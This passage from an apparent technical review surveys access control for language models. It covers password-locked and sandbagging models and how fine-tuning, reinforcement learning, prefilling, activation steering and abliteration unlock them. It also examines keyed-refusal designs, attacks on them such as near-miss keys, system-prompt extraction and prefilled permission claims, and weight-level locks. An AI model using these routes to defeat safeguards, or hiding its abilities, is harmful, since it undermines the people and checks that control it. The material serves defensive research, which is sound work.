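| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Code critique | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
| Multiple choice | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

The locks suppressed the models' abilities. On mathematics, the locked model solved roughly 45% of problems with the password and about 3% without it. On multiple choice, it still got about 35% right without the password, above the 25% expected from guessing.

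Password-locked models were also fairly hard to unlock by prompting. In the mathematics task, Greenblatt and colleagues tried paraphrases of the password, up to ten solved examples in the prompt and two simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). None of these worked, but some phrases very close to the password did. Like a passport layer, a password lock has no exact rule for what counts as valid. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found the same weakness in a password lock on harmful behaviour. Altered spellings and some wrong passwords reopened that lock, even with a filter that normalised spelling and blocked the password.

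### Unlocking with a few good answers

To remove a lock, the team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. These problems did not include the password and were separate from those used for locking and for the final test.

On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. The team trained on it for 256 to 1,024 passes. They chose the number of passes that gave the best test score, which probably makes the attack look slightly better than it would be in practice. In mathematics, training on 512 demonstrations raised the model's score back to about 45%, close to its score with the password. A run on one of the long-answer tasks took about an hour on a single H100 GPU.

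Multiple choice took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete written answer is more informative than a single choice and harder to memorise. A simplified calculation shows how large this difference could be. Suppose the locked model behaves like a mixture of the two models it imitates:

P(y | x) = w P_strong(y | x) + (1 − w) P_weak(y | x),

where w is close to 1 with the password and close to 0 without it. Training on a good answer increases w if that answer is more likely under the strong behaviour. Suppose the strong behaviour gives each word of a 200-word solution a probability of 0.8, and the weak behaviour gives it 0.6. The whole solution is then (0.8/0.6)^200, or about 10^25, times as likely under the strong behaviour. For a multiple-choice answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35, the ratio is only 1.7, and it would take more than 100 questions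 to reach 10^25. These probabilities are invented and a real network has no single number w, but the result is consistent with the gap the team found.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the team used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the unlocked model did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of its score with the password, however many answers they used. The unlocked model also did not reach the full score on code critique. The team thinks this is probably because the strong model for that task had been trained with reinforcement learning, which gave better results than fine-tuning on the reference critiques. Training on the strong model's own answers closed the gap on code critique and the other tasks.

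This last result is a problem for an owner who sells passwords. A customer with the password can get the locked model to write strong answers, then fine-tune it on those answers with the password removed from the prompts. The customer doesn't need GPT-4 or any expertise in the subject, and anyone can use the resulting model without a password.

### One kind of problem unlocks others

An attacker may have good answers to only some of the problems the lock covers. To test this, the team divided the mathematics problems into algebra, geometry and number problems, and trained on 512 demonstrations from one group at a time. The model recovered its ability in all three groups. Training on one difficulty level also restored its ability at the others. Results for multiple-choice questions varied more, depending on which subject the team used for training.

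The team also locked a single model on both code and mathematics. Without the password, it answered about 5% of the problems correctly. Training it on only one of the two subjects raised its average accuracy across both to roughly 30%, about the same as training it on both.

In another set of models, each subject had its own password, and a password for the wrong subject produced weak answers. Training on demonstrations from one subject still unlocked the others about as well. An owner might want to sell access to coding and mathematics separately, but a buyer with the weights and the coding password could probably unlock both.

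Using several passwords also weakened the locks. When each level of mathematics had its own password, the model solved about 31% of problems without a password, compared with 4% when the lock used a single password. The model presumably couldn't reliably identify a problem's level, so it couldn't learn which password to require.

The credential can be the language and notation of a problem instead of a phrase. In one variation, the model answered problems well in English but poorly in Spanish with a different mathematical notation. A few good answers in the Spanish format were enough to unlock the model.

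### When answers can only be graded

Some attackers can recognise a good answer without being able to write one. For instance, a programmer can run code to see whether it works. Reinforcement learning uses these judgements to train a model on its own attempts, without demonstrations.

In one method, called expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the team trained it on the best 64 answers. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 answers. In another method, they took two answers to each of 1,100 problems and trained the model to prefer the better one, for 12 rounds. Both methods recovered most of the model's ability in code and code critique, provided that its weak answers were good enough to start with.

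Mathematics was harder to unlock. If the locked model solves 3% of problems, about 19 of its first 640 answers are correct, so at least 45 of the 64 that go into training are wrong. When the locked model imitated a source of random words instead of a weak model, it produced no good answers to reward, so reinforcement learning failed. An owner could exploit this by making the locked answers useless instead of poor. But this would give little protection against an attacker with demonstrations, because models locked this way took only slightly more demonstrations to unlock.

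The attacker can also fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on just 16 answers of middling quality helped a lot, and often led to high scores in fewer steps.

### Locks trained from scratch

The models in these tests had learned their skills before the team added the lock. Fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes to a network, so a lock present from the start of training might be harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a toy task because training a large language model from scratch would have been too expensive.

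The task used 32 simple functions, each of which turns four digits into another four. The model might have to apply function 3 to 1 6 1 8, giving 0 9 0 7, and then function 5, giving 0 0 7 9. It learned to apply all 32 functions when given the password, and otherwise to treat 16 of them as if they left the digits unchanged.

Locks trained from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to remove as locks added later. Locks added later were also harder to remove when they had been trained on more examples. The attack still succeeded in every case with a small number of demonstrations. These models had only 18 million parameters, so the factor of two to four may not apply to a large language model.

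### Why so little training is enough

Most likely, the ability remains in the weights and the password only determines whether the model uses it. During locking, the model is trained to give strong answers on half of the examples, so it has to keep the skill. Fine-tuning then only has to change when the model uses it. A jump from 3% to about 45% after fine-tuning on one worked solution would be very hard to explain if the skill had gone, because one solution cannot teach a model algebra, geometry and number theory.

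*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that an attacker can also recover part of the hidden ability without retraining the weights, by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. This technique, called prefilling, doesn't require demonstrations either.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal values as it runs. The researchers recorded these values on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and used the difference to correct the model when the password was absent. They tested the method on eleven password-locked models. Making the recordings requires the password, so the method suits a dishonest customer better than an outsider. The customer could then pass on the model and the correction to others,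 who wouldn't need the password.

All users of a password-locked model run the same weights, and only their input differs. A key that rearranges the weights gives authorised users a different network from everyone else's, so an attacker may have more to repair.

### Limits of the experiment

The main models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion. They trained two locked versions that imitated an eight-billion-parameter model. One was weak at a broad range of tasks unless it received a password. The other was weak only at computer-security puzzles, and its password was indenting the descriptions of its software tools by two spaces instead of the usual four.

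Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both the broadly locked and the narrowly locked model. The broadly locked model always scored higher after this training than it did with the password. On the security puzzles, training improved the narrowly locked model by about 35 percentage points, while the password improved it by only 13. These results suggest that training did more than remove the lock. Some models without locks also improved after a single demonstration, so the size of a gain does not reliably show how much ability a lock was hiding.

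Demonstrations from other tasks generally unlocked the broad model but not the narrow one. This fits the earlier results, in which Greenblatt and colleagues had locked every subject they tested, so training on any of them pushed the model towards answering well without the password. The narrow model already performed at full strength on everything except security puzzles, so training on good answers to other questions had little to correct. An owner who restricts a single capability may therefore be able to let customers fine-tune the model for other work without accidentally unlocking it. The lock would still be weak against someone with even one good example of the restricted task.

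Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities of its own accord (sandbagging), because their models were trained directly on strong answers. In the slides *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (2024), team member Krasheninnikov therefore treats the results as only moderate evidence about sandbagging. This reservation matters less for access control. An owner who wants paying users to get strong answers has to train the model to give them, so the owner's lock would have the same weakness.

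Two other limits do matter to owners. Unlocking worked less well without good demonstrations, which may be scarce for the dangerous skills that an owner would most want to restrict. The team also did not try to train the locks to resist removal. In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt say that a company trying to hide its model's abilities could probably rig tests that rely on fine-tuning.

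### Training locks to survive fine-tuning

Research on resistance to fine-tuning mostly concerns open-weight models whose developers want to prevent access to harmful knowledge. These safeguards usually have no password, but an attacker has the same access to the weights, and the same means of changing them, as with a password-locked model. The results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, notes that researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures.

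Some methods try to make fine-tuning slow. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) analyses a technique that adds layers to a network and changes its weights without changing its output. For example, if a network multiplies its input by 3, the owner can replace this weight with two, 1,000 and 0.003, whose product is also 3. Changing the small weight by 0.001 now changes the product by 1, so training must take very small steps to avoid large errors. These steps hardly move the ordinary weights elsewhere in the network, so training takes much longer.

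However, someone with white-box access can multiply 1,000 by 0.003 and use the resulting weight of 3. The same should work for whole matrices if only the added layer lies between them. The attacker can then remove the protection without having to defeat it, as with a signature check beside a classifier.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports a lasting effect on quality as well as speed. The researchers fine-tuned locked and unlocked models for 5,000 steps at several learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights. With constant learning rates, the best loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, was 2.51 for the locked model and 2.37 for the unlocked one, so the attacker gets a worse but still usable model. If they measured loss in the usual way, this is like choosing among 12.3 equally likely words at each point instead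 of 10.7.

Slowing down training may also be a poor defence for a password lock in particular, because removing the lock takes little training. If a defence made the one-hour attack a thousand times longer, the attack would still take only about 1,000 GPU-hours, far less than training a large model from scratch.

The clearest evidence against current safeguards comes from attacks that skip fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests prefilling and abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. Neither attack trains the model by gradient descent, so a defence that only makes such training difficult does not stop them. The paper concludes that the safeguards improve basic safety but leave the harmful knowledge from the original training in place. It also proposes including abliteration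 in the safety training so that the model learns to withstand it. This partial remedy reduced the success of both abliteration and fine-tuning attacks.

Some researchers have tried to make password locks deeper in a similar way, using a method called circuit breaking. They train the model's internal values, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* describes these locks as the limit of what its attack can handle. That is encouraging for owners, though other attacks may still break the locks.

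The strongest evidence that a model can resist hostile fine-tuning comes from leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than in any comparable earlier test they found. By contrast, fine-tuning on one solution of a few hundred words, repeated 1,024 times (less than a million words in total), was often enough to undo most of a password lock. The filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in all but one case, although attacks on their internal values were surprisingly effective when the test used multiple-choice questions.

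Attacks such as prefilling can only draw out what a model already contains, which probably explains much of this difference. A password can't draw out missing knowledge either, so an owner who wants authorised users to have the restricted capability would have to give them a second model, or additional weights that contain it, and then protect those.

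## Language models trained to refuse without a credential

A company that sells access to a model usually doesn't want it to give deliberately bad answers, because honest users might act on them. Several researchers have instead trained language models to refuse openly when a request lacks a credential. The simplest design is Tang and colleagues' key-prompt method (2024). *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* reports that they trained models to refuse every instruction unless the prompt contained the correct key. Later systems restrict only part of a model's knowledge or give different users different permissions.

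Someone who has the weights can probably undo these locks by fine-tuning, as with the password-locked models. The locks make more sense for a model that stays on the owner's server, where their success depends on whether the model refuses the right requests and whether outsiders can fake or steal a credential.

### Teaching a model when to refuse

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, divide a model's knowledge into public knowledge, which anyone may use, and privileged knowledge, which requires a key. The key is a string of ten random tokens. Authorised users put it in the system prompt, the part of the input that holds standing instructions and comes before the user's question. For each training question, the team prepared a detailed answer and a refusal, and trained the model to prefer one of them:

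| Question | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Answer | Answer |
| Privileged | Answer | Refusal |

The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. Let x be a question, λ the key, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The model being trained gives a response the probability f, and the frozen copy gives it f_ref. For a privileged question with the key, the loss is

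−log σ(β log [f(y_w | λ, x) / f_ref(y_w | λ, x)] − β log [f(y_l | λ, x) / f_ref(y_l | λ, x)]).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the answer and halving that of the refusal lowers the loss to 0.22. When a privileged question comes without the key, the answer and the refusal swap places in the formula.

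*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) uses ordinary next-word training. Each example appears twice, once with a key and the correct answer, and once without a key, where the answer is replaced by a fixed marker that means the request is blocked. There are separate keys for general, coding and mathematics requests. K-OTG also scrambles the model's final hidden states, the internal numbers from which its last layer calculates the next word. Software shuffles these numbers, flips some of their signs and applies three random reflections. For an authorised request, the software is meant to undo these operations exactly. The scramble differs for each request because the software derives it from a secret on the server and a new random number.

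Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train the model to write out a decision before it responds. The system prompt lists the user's permission labels, for example "chemistry". The model then writes down which permission the question requires, which permissions the user has and whether they match. It should answer only if

C_required ⊆ C_user,

which means that the user has every label the request requires. If a chemist asks a biology question, the model should write that the permissions don't match and then refuse. The training examples include users with all the necessary labels, users with the wrong labels and members of the public with none. There is no special loss for security. The model simply learns to predict the written decision and the response as one continuous text.

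The written step seems to influence the response. In one of the fine-tuned models, the hidden states for permitted and forbidden requests overlapped at the end of the prompt, but formed separate clusters once the model had written its decision. The team also inserted false statements into the prompt or the written step, for instance that a user with the right permission didn't have it. This raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, whether they changed the prompt or the written step.

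### Wrong answers and wrong refusals

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM on two kinds of privileged knowledge, medicine and facts about invented authors. For medicine, they used about 7,300 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online forum. For the invented authors, they first taught the models 200 biographies, with 20 questions about each author, and then restricted the information about 20 of the authors.

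The medical lock based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 was right about whether to answer 99.8% of the time. It refused no request it should have answered and, judging by the scores, answered about one in 200 of those it should have refused. GPT-4 rated its medical answers with the key at 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same subject. Its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 65.2% to 63.9%.

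Liu and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, from which readers can calculate how often the model wrongly refused and how often it wrongly answered. Their baseline figures imply 4,000 requests that the model should have answered and 400 that it should have refused.

| Model | Answered without permission, of 400 | Wrongly refused, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 69 (17%) | 103 (2.6%) |
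| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 5 (1%) | 77 (1.9%) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 43 (11%) | 188 (4.7%) |

The 13-billion-parameter model again had the best overall record on medicine, where it made no mistakes. Llama 3 scored 94.75% on questions about authors but still answered one forbidden question in nine. Its accuracy was high because the test had ten times as many permitted requests as forbidden ones. Medicine is presumably easier to restrict because medical questions look different from other questions, whereas the model could only tell restricted authors from unrestricted ones by remembering their names.

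The difficulty also increases with the number of permissions. Li and colleagues compared Chain-of-Authorization with their own trained version of SudoLM, which used permission labels instead of the random key. The table shows how often eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 answered correctly when the user had permission.

| Test | Labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chain-of-Authorization | SudoLM with labels |
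|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | 3 | 68.16% | 67.76% | 24.35% |
| MMLU | 57 | 69.49% | 62.87% | 14.42% |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 100 | 89.49% | 86.13% | 14.76% |
| CovidQA (medical papers) | 1,234 | 67.59% | 62.14% | 19.99% |
| Mobile-Actions (operating a phone) | 5 | 95.31% | 95.00% | 66.56% |

Chain-of-Authorization lost little accuracy on most tests but more than six percentage points on MMLU, where the model has to identify which of 57 subjects a question belongs to before it can check the permission. A small separate model was even worse at identifying the subject, and using it for this step reduced MMLU accuracy to 55.50%.

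SudoLM's score of 14.42% on MMLU is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so that model must have refused many permitted questions or answered them in an unusable form. When users had a label for the wrong subject, the SudoLM versions of three models also gave them between 79% and 100% of the forbidden WMDP answers, while Chain-of-Authorization gave at most 0.14%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SudoLM, whose designers intended it for a single key and list its lack of further access levels as a limitation. But it shows that a model that has learned to respond to one key may not learn to compare permissions.

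Li and colleagues also found that the training was sensitive to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, the model couldn't distinguish authorised from unauthorised users and only guessed at answers. It started to learn the difference above 0.0001. Model size probably matters too. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, let through 6.54% of forbidden requests from users with no permissions, even when nobody was trying to trick it, while the two larger models let through none.

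There is less evidence about K-OTG, because most of its tests used about 20 examples each. On the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the right key produced suitable output for 93% to 96% of prompts, and a key for a different role did so for 3% to 8%. On school mathematics problems, the locked model scored 66.7% with its key, compared with 94.4% for the original model, a difference of only five or six questions. A smaller Qwen model did slightly better with the lock than without it, so it is unclear from these tests how much K-OTG reduces a model's ability. The loss of speed is clearer, with Llama's output falling from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second. Khan expects better code to reduce this delay.

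### What counts as the right key

SudoLM uses a static key that the model itself has to recognise. To test whether outsiders could guess it, Liu and colleagues generated ten random keys for each model at each of three lengths (five, ten and twenty tokens). With these keys, the models refused every privileged question, and the team concluded that only the exact key works.

The test is far too small to support that conclusion. Llama 2 chooses from 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^45 possible ten-token keys, and nobody will find the right one by chance. Even if the model accepted any string with at least three of the ten tokens in the right places, a random guess would succeed only about once in 270 billion attempts, so 30 guesses would almost certainly miss this weakness. A better test would start from the correct key and change one token, then two, and so on. Greenblatt and colleagues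 found phrases close to their password that unlocked a model, and image classifiers accepted counterfeit passports with values quite different from the genuine ones.

If each correct token made the model noticeably more likely to answer, an attacker could improve a guess gradually, as with the passports. Guessing one position at a time would take at most 320,000 attempts (32,000 tokens for each of ten positions) instead of 10^45. Whether SudoLM responds to partly correct guesses in this way is unknown. An attacker with the weights could look for much smaller changes in the probability of an answer than a user of the service would see.

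The guessing results are also hard to reconcile with the results for the invented authors. Llama 3 refused every privileged question with a wrong key, yet it answered about 11% of those with no key. Perhaps a wrong key made the model more likely to refuse, or the two tests used different questions.

K-OTG avoids near misses because a program, not the model, compares the keys. The program looks in the prompt for the exact token sequence of a valid key, or takes the user's role directly from the login system. If it finds neither, it returns the block marker without having the model generate any text. This external check is as easy to delete as the signature verifier beside the image classifier. Deleting both the check and the scrambling step would leave an ordinary password lock, in which a language model is trained to expect a phrase in its prompt.

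The scramble adds less protection than its mathematics suggests, because it runs in software around the model and does not change the weights. When Khan repeated six prompts with five different random numbers, an authorised user got the same answer to each prompt every time. This confirms that the operations cancel out for authorised users, but it also means that the model works normally without them. Khan describes the method as access control, not "cryptographic secrecy", and assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling step from the server.

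K-OTG's keys aren't per-use tokens either, because the user presents the same key each time, even though the scramble changes with every request. Anyone who intercepts the key can replay it, and the server will generate a new random number for them. SudoLM's key has the same weakness, and its designers warn that a leak could expose the privileged knowledge. An owner who discovers a leak can replace a K-OTG key in the software, although the model would need more training to recognise the new key as well as it did the old one. Replacing SudoLM's key requires training the model again.

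Jiang, Jin and He (2024) warn in *Safeguarding System Prompts for LLMs* that hostile questions, and even some ordinary ones, can make a model reveal its system prompt, so a key kept there is not safe. This is harmless if the person asking supplied the key. But if a company puts the key in an application's system prompt and lets staff or customers use the application without seeing the key, any of them may be able to extract it and use it elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues propose a defence that detects such a leak and generates the answer again without the system prompt. With SudoLM, that would also remove the key, so if the defence wrongly detected a leak in the answer to a privileged question, the model would probably refuse to answer.

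Chain-of-Authorization's credential is a plain statement of what the user may do, which the provider's software writes into the system prompt after checking who the user is. There is no secret to steal, so an attacker would try to make the model act on a different statement. Li and colleagues tested prompts that dictated the beginning or style of the answer, prompts that cited made-up endorsements from experts and authorities, and an automated attack that rewrote its prompt after each failure. The attacks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time for users with the wrong permission. For users with no permission, the highest success rate was 9.12%, on the small Qwen model.

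Those results are encouraging, but the experiment with false statements suggests a more direct attack. The team inserted false statements that should lead to a refusal, and the model followed them. If it also follows false statements that should lead to an answer, an attacker could get one by prefilling "the permissions match" on any service that allows prefilling. A provider could prevent this by generating the decision itself and refusing to accept one from the user. Users running the model on their own machines wouldn't need this attack, since they could write the desired permission into the system prompt.

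### Locking several features at once

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) proposes a way for a provider to sell individual features of a chatbot, such as mathematics or summarising, while keeping the model on its own server. For comparison, the team trained password locks that refuse when the password is missing, similar to Tang and colleagues' design. These learned refusals can spread badly to features that were not locked. The table shows the scores of Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, on three features after the team locked only mathematics.

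| Feature that should still work | Original model | Password lock | Locket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Summarising | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The password lock almost disabled two features that it was supposed to leave alone. Locking more features could also weaken a lock that had worked. When the team locked only mathematics in DeepSeek-7B-Math, the model's mathematics score without a password fell from 0.40 to zero. When they locked database queries too, it scored 0.35 without a password, close to its original score. He and colleagues suspect that each round of fine-tuning overwrites some of what the model learned in earlier rounds.

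Locket therefore leaves the original model unchanged and puts each refusal in a separate LoRA adapter. When a customer logs in, ordinary software looks up which features they have paid for. It then adds together the adapters for the other features and attaches the result to the model. A customer who has bought only mathematics gets a model trained to refuse database queries, summaries and general knowledge questions. Each adapter is about 1.6% to 1.7% of the model's size, and attaching one takes about a second at the start of a session.

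To make the refusals hard to evade, the team trained each adapter against an artificial attack:

1. Take a question about the locked feature, with a refusal and a correct answer.
2. Search for a small change to the model's hidden states that makes it most likely to give the answer.
3. Keep this change in place and train the adapter until the model refuses anyway.
4. At the same time, penalise the adapter for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations.

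An attacker who uses the chatbot can change only the prompt, but a prompt works by changing the model's hidden states. An adapter that withstands the worst small change to those states should therefore withstand many prompts that were absent from training.

Adding several adapters together caused a new problem. All of them push the model towards refusing, so their sum pushed far too hard, and the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". Locket limits the strength of the sum in each layer. If ΔWᵢ is the change that adapter i makes to a layer's weights, the limit is

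c = τ × maxᵢ ‖ΔWᵢ‖,

where ‖ΔWᵢ‖ is the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any input, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, three adapters with norms of 3, 4 and 4 that all push in the same direction have a combined norm of 11. With τ = 0.8, the limit is 3.2, so Locket multiplies the sum by 3.2/11, or about 0.29.

With this limit, the locked features scored zero in every combination of the four main features, and the others lost at most seven percentage points. The limit needs careful adjustment. The team chose τ separately for each combination using 100 questions from each test set, which may make the results look slightly better than they would be on new questions. A provider with eight features would have to adjust the limit for 255 possible combinations, although changing one number takes much less work than training another model.

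Similar features are harder to separate. The team extended the test to eight features, five of which were school and university subjects such as law and philosophy. With seven features locked, the model still answered about 10% of law questions correctly, and the score on philosophy, the only subject users had paid for, fell from 0.49 to 0.34. A provider would do better to sell broad features that have little in common.

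Locket's adapters withstood attack much better than the password locks. He and colleagues used four methods to get around refusals, including two that optimise a prompt automatically. The most successful method got past the password locks in 68% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model and feature, but past Locket in at most 5%. These figures count as a success any response without words such as "sorry" or "unable", so some of the successes may have been useless answers, but the gap is still very large.

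### A permission check outside the model

In Locket, the customer never gives the model a credential. The paper argues, but does not test, that outsiders can guess passwords or extract them from a model, and that customers can share them. Locket's design removes these risks from the model but relies on the provider's login system. Two people can still share an account, as they do with other subscriptions, but the provider can see unusual use, require a second form of identification and cancel access without retraining anything.

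He and colleagues also reject a simpler arrangement, in which a separate classifier identifies the feature a prompt needs and blocks the prompt if the customer hasn't paid for that feature. They argue that this would require classifiers for many combinations of features. That seems doubtful, because one classifier for each feature and a list of what each customer may use would cover every combination. A more convincing objection is that classifiers make mistakes, as the outside classifier did on MMLU's 57 subjects, and that an attacker may be able to disguise a request from a small classifier in a way that the larger model behind it can still process.

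Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes to overcome this objection by using the model's internal activity to identify what kind of knowledge it is using. Wybitul starts from the problem that a question often doesn't show whether the answer is dangerous. Someone who wants to modify a virus to avoid the immune system can ask a series of innocent-looking questions, such as which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask the same thing. Only information about the person from outside the prompt, such as a confirmed position at a research institute, can distinguish the two.

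The proposed model would contain small expert modules for risky subjects, each with a gate that determines when the model uses it. During training, a technique called gradient routing controls which weights each example can change. Advanced virology texts would train the virology module, and the model would learn to open its gate whenever it needs that knowledge. A request would then go as follows:

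1. A user asks about the surface proteins, and the model starts to answer.
2. The model opens the gate to its virology module.
3. Software outside the model detects this and checks whether the user has permission to use advanced virology.
4. If the user has permission, the answer continues. If not, the software stops it.

Unlike the models in the other systems, this one doesn't need to learn whom to refuse. It always tries to help, and ordinary software decides who has permission, which it can do using signatures, expiry dates and lists of cancelled accounts. An attacker might get a question past a small external filter by writing it in code, but the model would still have to open the gate to answer.

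The design depends on the knowledge staying in the module. Virology overlaps with general biology and medicine, so the rest of the model might learn enough of it to answer some dangerous questions even with the gate closed. The gate might also block a harmless user who asks a school biology question. Wybitul presents the design as a concept, without experiments, and notes that gradient routing has shown promise only in smaller models. The developer would also have to choose the risky subjects before training, so it would be difficult to add one when a new danger appears.

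A version that could be introduced sooner would use existing classifiers to sort the model's answers, and Wybitul suggests starting with two categories. Most requests would need no verification, while those involving advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would require an organisational email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the organisation. In borderline cases, the model would continue its answer, and the provider would record the exchange for later review. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers work much the same way.

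Locket and the expert modules both work only if the provider keeps the weights private. A thief who stole a Locket model could run it without any adapters and get every feature at full quality, with no training. Someone with the weights of Wybitul's model could ignore the gate's signal. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* mentions two systems, AdapterSwap and FlexOlmo, that keep restricted knowledge in separate modules and add them only for authorised users. A thief who gets only the main model doesn't get that knowledge, but the owner still has to protect the modules' weights.

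## Tiered Language Models: a secret rearrangement of the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing all the weights, including those that hold restricted knowledge, and keeping only part of their arrangement secret. Anyone can load the resulting Tiered Language Model and use it as an ordinary language model. Authorised users also have a key, a list of pairs of positions in the network. Swapping the weights in each pair of positions gives the model extra abilities.

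The key rearranges about 5% of the weights without changing their values. The lock uses neither a verifier, which could be deleted from the file, nor a password that the model must recognise. An owner can add most parameter locks to a finished model, but has to prepare for this one during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Swapping 5% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model without this preparation, lowered its MMLU score from 74.7% to 50.8%.

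### What the key moves

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which combine information from different words, and neurons, which process each word further. The key swaps whole heads with heads in other layers, and whole neurons with neurons in other layers. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it moves.

A swap within one layer would have no effect, because a layer adds up the outputs of its neurons and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A network with four neurons shows the difference. Neurons A and B are in the first layer, and C and D are in the second. Each neuron multiplies its input by a single weight, and each layer adds its two results. The key swaps B and C. The table gives the network's output when the input is 1.

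| Stage | A, B | C, D | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | (1 + 3) × (4 + 2) = 24 | (1 + 4) × (3 + 2) = 25 |
| After private training | 1, 2 | 6, 2 | (1 + 2) × (6 + 2) = 24 | (1 + 6) × (2 + 2) = 28 |

After pretraining, the network gives nearly the same answer in both arrangements. Private training then changes only B and C, which raises the answer with the key to 28 and leaves the answer without it at 24.

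### Training both arrangements

Pretraining has to produce a network that works both with and without the swaps. Let θ stand for the weights in their public arrangement, as they appear in the released file, and K(θ) for the same weights after the swaps. The loss ℓ is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. A training step works like this:

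1. Run some public text through the public arrangement and calculate ℓ(θ).
2. Apply the key, run the text again and calculate ℓ(K(θ)).
3. Adjust the weights that the key moves, called S, using only the second loss: ∇ℓ(K(θ)).
4. Adjust all the other weights using the average of the two: ½∇ℓ(θ) + ½∇ℓ(K(θ)).

In the small network, S consists of B and C. Training adjusts B and C only to improve the answer with the key, but adjusts A and D to improve the answers both with and without it. If B and C are unhelpful in their public positions, training has to compensate by adjusting A and D. In the same way, training makes the public arrangement of a real model rely mainly on the 95% of weights that the key doesn't move.

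This prepares the model for the second stage, in which the owner applies the key and trains on private data. Only the weights in S change. They are still part of the public model, so the loss includes a penalty for altering its behaviour:

L = ℓ_private(K(θ)) + β KL(p_before ‖ p_now).

Here p_before is the public arrangement's prediction for a piece of public text before this stage, and p_now is its current prediction. The penalty measures the difference between them, summed over every possible next token y:

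KL(p_before ‖ p_now) = Σ p_before(y) log [p_before(y) / p_now(y)].

For example, if the public model used to give two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and now gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.09. If the probabilities haven't changed, the penalty is zero. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1. With a smaller β, the keyed arrangement learned more from the private data, but the public model drifted further from its original behaviour.

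The public arrangement of the weights doesn't acquire the private ability, and neither stage trains it to refuse or to give bad answers. A password-locked model, by contrast, learns to perform badly when the password is missing.

### What the key unlocked

The team trained one model with 180 million parameters on 18 billion tokens of English web text and another with 650 million parameters on 65 billion tokens. Models this small have no dangerous abilities worth locking, so the team used three harmless substitutes.

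The first was Spanish. The 650-million-parameter model was trained on four billion tokens of Spanish text with the key applied. Its predictions of Spanish improved steadily with the key but not without it, and its English stayed about the same in both arrangements. The keyed model's Spanish was still far from perfect. When asked to complete "The capital of Spain is" in Spanish, it wrote that the capital was one of the cities in the province of Madrid, while the public model repeated a meaningless phrase.

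The second was following instructions, which the same model learned from a public dataset called Alpaca. Another language model judged the answers. With the key, the win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 training steps, while without it the rate fell from the same level to about 15%. The two rates mirror each other, which suggests that the judge compared the two arrangements directly. If so, the results show that the key made a large difference, but not whether the model followed instructions well by ordinary standards or whether the public model got worse.

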